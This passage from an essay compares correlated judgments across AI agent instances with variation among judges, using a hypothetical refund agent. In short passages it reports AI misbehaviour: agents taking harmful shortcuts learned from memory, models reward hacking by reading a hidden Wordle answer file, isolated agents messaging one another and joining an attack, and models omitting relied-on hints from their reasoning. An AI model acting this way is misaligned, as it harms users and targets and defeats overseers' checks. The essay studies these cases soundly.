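Other panels have done somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt added less independence than changing the family. Kohli found that family made much less difference, and his three most correlated pairs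 each came from two different developers, so using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with more than 350 models in all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

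Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms screening applicants for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But if every firm had ranked the applicants perfectly, all 20 would have interviewed the same quarter, and 75% would have got no interviews. The 20% figure therefore reflects both shared mistakes and shared correct rankings, so it is weak evidence that correlated models wrongly reject the same people everywhere.

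### Independent compared with what?

Measured correlations can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. When something surprising happens, every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and people is more informative than the 0.77, as long as the earlier studies of people used similar questions and calculations.

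Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, generalize this kind of doubt. To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Some baselines account only for each model's accuracy. But if some questions are harder than others, models will succeed and fail together even if they don't influence each other or share any unusual habit.

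In Begin's experiment, the copies are separate runs of one model, and their answers to any one question are independent random draws. Their errors correlate across questions only because the model is more likely to err on some questions than on others. The runs count as independent if the researcher treats those differences as part of the baseline, and as correlated otherwise.

Jo and colleagues, including Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the paper that reported the 60% figure, reanalyzed its data. When they added a difficulty for each question to the baseline, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, which would leave none to attribute to monoculture.

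The choice of models also affects the result. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, because any question that all of those models got wrong looked like a hard question. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. In a second, more varied collection of models, answers clustered by developer rather than by skills such as mathematics, and they concluded that this collection showed some monoculture.

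Kohli's data suggest that question difficulty explains only a small part of why the models make the same mistakes. He estimated difficulty from how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences, so a mistake shared by all the models couldn't make a question look hard. Independent models would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, while the actual panel reached 72%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when he divided the questions more finely. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on his three sets of sentences, about twice as many as the models. This evidence is incomplete because a question can be easy for people and hard for language models for reasons unrelated to any shared habit.

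The right baseline depends on what the company wants to know. If it is deciding whether to pay for a second model's vote, it needs the plain correlation, because two models that fail together are a poor check on each other whatever the reason. If it wants to know whether the models fail together because of similar training, it has to allow for how hard each request is. But when the objective is unclear, this adjustment can hide a shared misreading. If every model took "unfairly" in the narrow sense when the company meant the broad one, all of them would get the hospital requests wrong. A baseline that inferred difficulty from the models' answers would then classify those requests as hard, and the results would not show that the models had misread the objective in the same way.

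### Memory carried between tasks

The discussion so far has assumed that instances share only a model and a prompt. If the company also lets them save notes or past verdicts for later instances, decisions can become correlated even when the model has no leaning.

Suppose the company's memory starts with one hospital customer who got a refund and one who didn't. Each new instance copies a randomly chosen verdict from the memory and adds the result to it. Before the process starts, every new customer has a 50% chance of a refund. But an early run of refunds makes later refunds more likely, and after a million decisions the number of refunds is equally likely to be anywhere from almost none to almost a million. The correlation between any two decisions is 1/3, so the overall refund rate varies as much as it would across only three independent decisions.

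Real agents draw lessons from their memories as well as copying verdicts. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose records associate refunds with good ratings, and which then offers refunds that nobody requested. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut against the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of the cases. Because the researchers designed the histories to be misleading, this figure isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents take such shortcuts.

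Memory can make an agent too lenient or too strict. In one scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for such errors, an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost packages and extends them to customers who signed for their goods. In another, an agent picks up a forum's claim about dishonest customers and starts turning down anyone who returns a lot of purchases.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, observed the change from chance to habit within single runs. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with all earlier games in the series kept in context. A hidden file contained the answer. The models often played several games before first opening the file,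 but a model that had opened it once was almost certain to open it again.

A simple explanation is that the context then included the file's location and a record that reading it had worked. Two other models never opened the file in this setup, so the result doesn't hold for every model. Where it does hold, the ten games are far from independent chances to cheat. The model first cheats at different points in different runs, and most of what it does afterwards depends on that timing.

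### Messages between instances

Instances that run at the same time can also influence each other directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an OpenAI security test that went wrong. It reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined a single attack on another company.

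A refund agent that could post advice for other instances might spread a mistaken reading of "unfairly", or a correction, in the same way. A company that tests each instance separately can't measure this correlation, because it arises only when the instances run together.

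## How the contrast with courts changes

Judges also share texts and influence one another, so they can make mistakes together or independently. The argument that contrasts courts with AI systems assumes that judges settle unclear texts one case at a time, and that a judge's mistake stays local until someone corrects it. Records of judges' decisions only partly support these assumptions.

### Judges who follow formulas

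*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (August 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a hearing, the magistrate either releases the defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or requires a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before being released. The researchers tried to match each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a chain of at most five yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age, pending cases and past warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the decisions.

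That figure excludes the roughly 18% of cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict. The researchers removed these cases before building the final trees. A tree that matched 85% of a magistrate's remaining cases would therefore match only about 70% of all her cases.

The researchers read 100 of the removed cases. Every one involved an error on a form, a record from outside the county, or a detail from the hearing that was missing from the data. For example, two defendants faced the same family assault charge, but the magistrate granted a personal bond only in the case where the violence was less severe. The researchers call such cases noise in their data. For the comparison with AI, these cases are the study's best evidence of case-by-case judgment, because the magistrate responded to a relevant fact that the standard records had no field for.

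The trees also differed from one magistrate to another. Age mattered to all 21, while race was among the leading variables for only 12. For defendants aged 24 or younger, two magistrates' trees gave opposite answers 94% of the time. In matched pairs of similar cases, a single magistrate made the same decision in both 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of a magistrate's apparent inconsistency may be a response to facts missing from the data, but missing facts affect both figures, so the gap between them is good evidence that the outcome depends on who decides.

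A single magistrate therefore looks a lot like the system in premise 4, with one formula for most of her cases. The damage from a mistaken formula is limited because she hears only some of the county's cases. Suppose each of the 21 magistrates had an independent one-in-three chance of adopting the same mistaken reading. The chance that all of them would adopt it would be about one in ten billion. If one model replaced them all, the chance would be one in three. Real magistrates are not independent, since they share laws and training, but they are clearly not copies of each other.

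### The luck of the draw

Asylum cases are an older and better-known measure of how much judges differ. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that an applicant's chance of winning asylum in the United States depended strongly on the immigration judge's gender and previous work. A clerk often assigns the case to a judge at random, and that assignment may be the most important moment in the case. Pickens (2019) charts the study's figures in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Rates ranged from 34% for men with a background in government to 64% for women who had worked for a non-governmental organization.

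These averages don't prove that two judges would have decided the same claim differently. If clerks assign cases at random only within each court, part of the gap could reflect stronger claims in cities with more women judges. But a 17-point difference over so many cases is hard to attribute to chance.

TRAC, a research group that analyzes government records, found that asylum denial rates had differed widely from judge to judge between 1994 and early 2005. In August 2006, the US attorney general ordered the agency that runs the immigration courts to review the findings. But in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016), TRAC concluded that the choice of judge had come to matter more.

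Factors unrelated to a case can also influence judges. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges imposed longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that parole boards grow harsher as a session goes on and more lenient after a meal, along with a reply that attributes much of this pattern to the order in which the boards hear cases.

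So premise 2 is wrong as a general description of courts. Judges' decisions do vary with the facts, as in the premise, but judges also follow private formulas, differ from their colleagues and respond to irrelevant things. If courts handle unclear texts better than AI systems do, the reason must be how courts deal with this variation.

### Reasons and precedent

Neither a judge's stated reasons nor a model's are a fully reliable explanation of a decision. Judges usually have to give reasons, but these may not be why they decided as they did. Arbel and Hoffman quote the American lawyer Jerome Frank, who argued in 1930 that judges mostly work backward from a conclusion they have already reached. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which leading models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time in most settings.

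But a judge's reasons are also useful after the decision, because the losing party can challenge them and other judges can adopt or reject them. The refund agent can write equally polished reasons, but they are useful in this way only if the company stores them and somebody reads them.

Under precedent, one judge's decision guides later judges. Caputo argues that language models already have something like precedent. He compares training data to past decisions, and fine-tuning (a later round of training on selected examples) to the precedents most relevant to the case.

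The comparison with courts works better for how a model reaches a verdict than for how anyone corrects it. A lawyer can name the earlier case that hurts her client and argue that it was different or wrongly decided, but a customer who is refused a refund can't find out which training examples led the agent to its narrow reading, let alone dispute them. Precedent also grows with every ruling, while the refund agent's training ended before it handled any customers. As Caputo notes, a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with, whereas a training example only makes some answers more likely.

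A closer counterpart is a database of past verdicts that the company shows to each instance. But the Steam experiment showed that a model may copy the outcomes of past cases even when the facts don't justify it. Caputo proposes a more careful version, in which members of the public decide many variations of a case and explain their decisions. A model could then learn which differences people think matter. For example, the company might ask customers about hospital stays, floods and forgotten parcels, then train the refund agent on their answers and reasons.

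### Appeals and disagreements

The losing side in a court case has a strong motive to find mistakes in the ruling and can appeal to a different judge. The refund company could let refused customers ask for a second decision. But a second instance of the same agent has the same weights and instructions, so it would probably repeat any mistake that came from them.

A different model may not be independent enough either. Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and models to infer it. Practicing lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. But the models' errors were strongly correlated, so Arbel and Hoffman concluded that a panel of models offers replication "rather than independent verification". The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. A second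 model would therefore be least useful in unusual cases, where an appeal matters most. A human reviewer who can pay refunds is closer to an appeal court, although a company can't afford one for every refusal.

Appeals have limits in courts too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* points out that appeal courts typically defer to the first judge. Taylor notes in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* that the asylum study covered four levels of decision, two of them appeals. The study still recommended more effective and independent appellate review.

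Disagreement between courts can draw attention to an unclear text. When two U.S. federal appeals courts read a statute differently, lawyers call it a circuit split. Such splits are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case. A split shows that informed judges can read the words in two ways, and the judges on each side explain their reading in their opinions.

A single agent gives such signals only if its verdicts vary. Suppose ten hospital customers compare their results on a consumer website. If the agent pays each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they find a difference is

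1 − *p*¹⁰ − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This is about 99% when *p* is 0.6, but only about 18% when the agent has settled on the narrow reading and *p* is 0.02. The more firmly the agent holds a mistaken reading, the less likely its customers are to discover that another was possible.

Inconsistent results are less informative than a circuit split, though. Ten customers with different results would know that something was wrong, but not that the cause was the word "unfairly". A company could learn more by running two different models on a sample of requests and having a person read the cases where they disagree. Arbel and Hoffman make a similar proposal for contracts, in which disagreement between models would call for closer argument in court. Either method would miss a mistake that the models share.

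### Rewriting the text

A legislature can settle an unclear text by changing it. When Congress passes a law that overturns a court's decision, Caputo describes the law as a message that the court extended its earlier cases in the wrong direction. The refund company can clarify its system prompt in an afternoon by adding a sentence about hospital stays.

Of the legal mechanisms, amendment has the strongest counterpart for agents, but the law supplements it in two ways. He et al. note that legislatures and agencies leave records of why they chose their words, which later judges can consult, while the sets of principles used to train models usually have no such record. American courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. An agent can't strike down the word "unfairly", and its closest equivalent is to stop and ask what the company meant.

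### Two legal tools tested on language models

He and his colleagues tested two of these legal mechanisms on language models. In one experiment, they prescribed a method of interpretation, as a legal system does when it tells judges to follow the ordinary meaning of the words. In the other, they rewrote ambiguous rules, as an agency or legislature might.

They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and took real conversations with a chatbot from a public collection called WildChat. For each conversation, an interpreter had to say whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

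*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of interpreters who give each answer, and the sum runs over the answers. With two possible answers, *H* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five interpreters gives 0.72.

The first experiment used five open models from three developers as interpreters. With no prescribed method, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. Such disagreement occurred in more than 85% of conversations for two rules, including one that required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The models tended to read rules broadly by default, but for some rules most of them preferred a narrow reading.

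The researchers then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told all the models to follow one of 12 methods for reading them. One was to read the rule narrowly, as a textualist judge might, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. The other ten came from more detailed legal maxims. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models received no method. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

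In the second experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as 12 interpreters by following each of the 12 methods in turn. A smaller model rewrote five rules. The researchers kept the versions that produced the least disagreement, as long as most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. They tested these versions on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| What the original rule requires | What the rewritten rule requires | Entropy before | Entropy after |
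|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | Not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

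Even the worst of these rules produced, on average, only about as much disagreement as one dissenter among 12 interpreters, which is an entropy of 0.41. After the rules were rewritten, the interpreters almost always agreed.

Some of this agreement probably arose because the rewritten rules require less. The first three turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do the opposite. Whether a soup recipe "opposes" torture is debatable, but the recipe plainly doesn't promote torture. The refund company could get similar agreement by changing "refund customers who were treated unfairly" to "never refuse a refund that our terms require". Instances would rarely disagree about the new rule, but the hospital customer would lose a claim that the old one might have supported. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting makes judgments more consistent without guaranteeing that they match what the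 rule's author intended.

Neither experiment measured how consistently one model reads the same rule. The first compared different models, and the second compared different methods given to one model. He and colleagues don't report running the same model repeatedly with the same rule and method, so the refund company can't use their results to estimate how much its own instances would vary. The results suggest that a clearer text leaves less room for different readings. If that also holds across instances of one model, both tools would make premise 4 more accurate, because they reduce variation whether or not the remaining reading is right.

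### The case against narrow rulings

Critics of judicial minimalism doubt that deciding one case at a time is a virtue even for judges. Law & Liberty's *Against Judicial Minimalism* argues that citizens learn little about their rights from a ruling tied to the facts of one case. Narrow rulings also leave later judges free to decide the next case as they like, which increases judges' discretion over time. Taken to its limit, minimalism would let a court rule for one side without giving reasons.

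*Reckless Caution* goes further and argues that the parts of minimalism contradict each other. Minimalists want narrow rulings, but they also want to change established practice only a little at a time. These aims could conflict at the refund company. If it has refused every late return for 20 years, paying the hospital customer on narrow grounds would break with its practice, but following that practice would mean applying a wide rule.

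Minimalists can answer the objection about discretion by pointing to their support for precedent, which binds later judges in similar cases. This defense doesn't work for the refund agent, which comes close to the critics' limiting case. Each decision covers one request, which is as narrow as minimalists want, but it doesn't bind later instances, so the next customer can't rely on it. The agent may also leave no reasons that anyone will read.

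According to premise 3, narrow decisions keep mistakes local. But wide rules can be easier to challenge, which weakens the original contrast. If the company publishes a rule that only breaches of its terms count as unfair, customers can object before the agent has refused anyone. A thousand separate refusals on unstated grounds may do the same damage and be much harder to challenge.

### Correcting every instance at once

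The most serious objection to the original argument is that a developer can correct every instance of a model at once. Caputo makes a related point about Constitutional AI, where a change to the written principles can spread quickly through the system without the need to retrain human reviewers.

In Harris County, all 21 magistrates received the same new bail rules, but each applied them differently. The rules came from the O'Donnell Consent Decree, a 2019 settlement in which the county agreed to replace its misdemeanor bail rules and give magistrates more discretion in the more serious cases. The bail decisions described earlier all date from after this change.

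Correction is useful only once someone has noticed the mistake. If an agent makes *n* wrong decisions a day, the total is

*n* × (days to notice + days to correct)

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 hospital customers a day, and the company takes 60 days to notice and one day to rewrite the prompt. The agent would refuse 61,000 people. Rewriting the prompt in a minute would spare only about 1,000 of them. A court that makes the same mistake in 50 cases a year and takes ten years to correct it wrongs 500 people. But if the company monitored its agent closely enough to notice within six hours, it could stop the agent after about 250 refusals and wrong fewer people than the court.

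The worry about scale remains even if a developer can quickly correct every instance of an agent, but it then depends on how quickly the developer detects mistakes. Courts can survive slow correction because each judge decides few cases. An agent's developer has to detect mistakes quickly, and the usual ways a court system detects them are weak or missing for agents.

Agents have the advantage of being easier to test than judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* points out that nobody can find out how a particular judge would decide a huge number of cases. But a company can give its agent 10,000 invented requests before any customer writes in. The company would then see how the agent treats hospital stays, if it thought to include them.

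A correction can also change verdicts it was not meant to affect, since models can be sensitive even to where an instruction appears in the prompt. A mistaken correction reaches every instance as quickly as a good one. The company can limit this risk by first testing the new prompt on past requests, or by giving it to a small share of instances and comparing their verdicts with those of the rest. The second method intentionally restores some of the variation that arises among courts without anyone planning it.

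### Who should flip the coin?

Some cases are so close that neither the text nor the facts decide them. Eric Posner, whose experiments found models more faithful to legal rules than judges were, still prefers that a human decide these cases. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said in his 2026 lecture that he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. He also stressed that judges work within a hierarchy of courts, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure, which would all be hard to reproduce artificially.

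Language models do seem to decide close cases at random. Arbel and Hoffman reanalyzed Jonathan Choi's test of paraphrased legal questions. GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the paraphrases for two of his five questions, and in 28% to 52% for another two. Choi took all five questions from hard-fought appeals, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary disputes.

Arbel and Hoffman are more optimistic than Posner that people can argue about a model's verdict. They propose that anyone who relies on a model's answer in court should disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so that the other side can run a competing test. The parties can also run the model many times, which they can't do with a judge. If 1,000 runs split almost evenly, they learn that the case is close, which a confident judicial opinion might have hidden.

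That answers part of Posner's objection, but the refund agent raises another problem. When 21 magistrates flip coins in close cases, some defendants win and others lose. If the company removes chance by always taking the agent's more likely answer, an agent that leans 51% toward refusal will refuse every hospital customer, even though no one decided that one near-even choice should settle all their requests. A person could instead settle the general question and give reasons, while the agent applies the answer to individual requests.

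### The premise restated

Premise 4 held that an AI system settles on one reading of its objective and applies it to every action. A version that survives the evidence is weaker about single decisions and more exact about large numbers of them:

*The instances of an agent share a tendency to settle an unclear objective in certain ways. Facts, wording and chance can change any single verdict, but the tendency affects every group of similar cases. It stays until someone changes the weights or text that the instances share, or lets them learn from one another.*

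The restated premise doesn't require the agent to hold an explicit reading or to give the same verdict every time. If the refund agent wrongly refuses 70% of hospital customers, the other 30% get their money, but another million decisions won't lower the refusal rate. For a model that answers one way almost every time, as GPT-5 did on breaking contracts, the restated premise is practically the same as the original.

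Many of the Houston magistrates followed formulas, and agents do respond to facts, sometimes to the right ones, so the contrast between a judge who considers each case afresh and a machine that applies one rule does not hold. The claim that a mistaken reading produces the wrong verdict in every affected action holds only where the agent's tendency is very strong.

The first and fifth premises hold, because objectives are still unclear and agents still act faster than people can check. Part of the sixth also holds, because a mistaken tendency is present in every instance of a model, even though it doesn't decide every case. A court system rarely has that problem, because its judges bring different tendencies to the same text.

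The third premise becomes more important, though for a different reason. Courts limit mistakes partly by ruling narrowly, but more by having many judges, parties who challenge them, and other bodies that can overrule them. A company can build some of these checks for its agent, with human appeals, tests on invented cases, and review by a second model. If the company uses the law's tools only to make the agent more consistent, it will remove the disagreements that might have helped it notice that the agent was consistently wrong.
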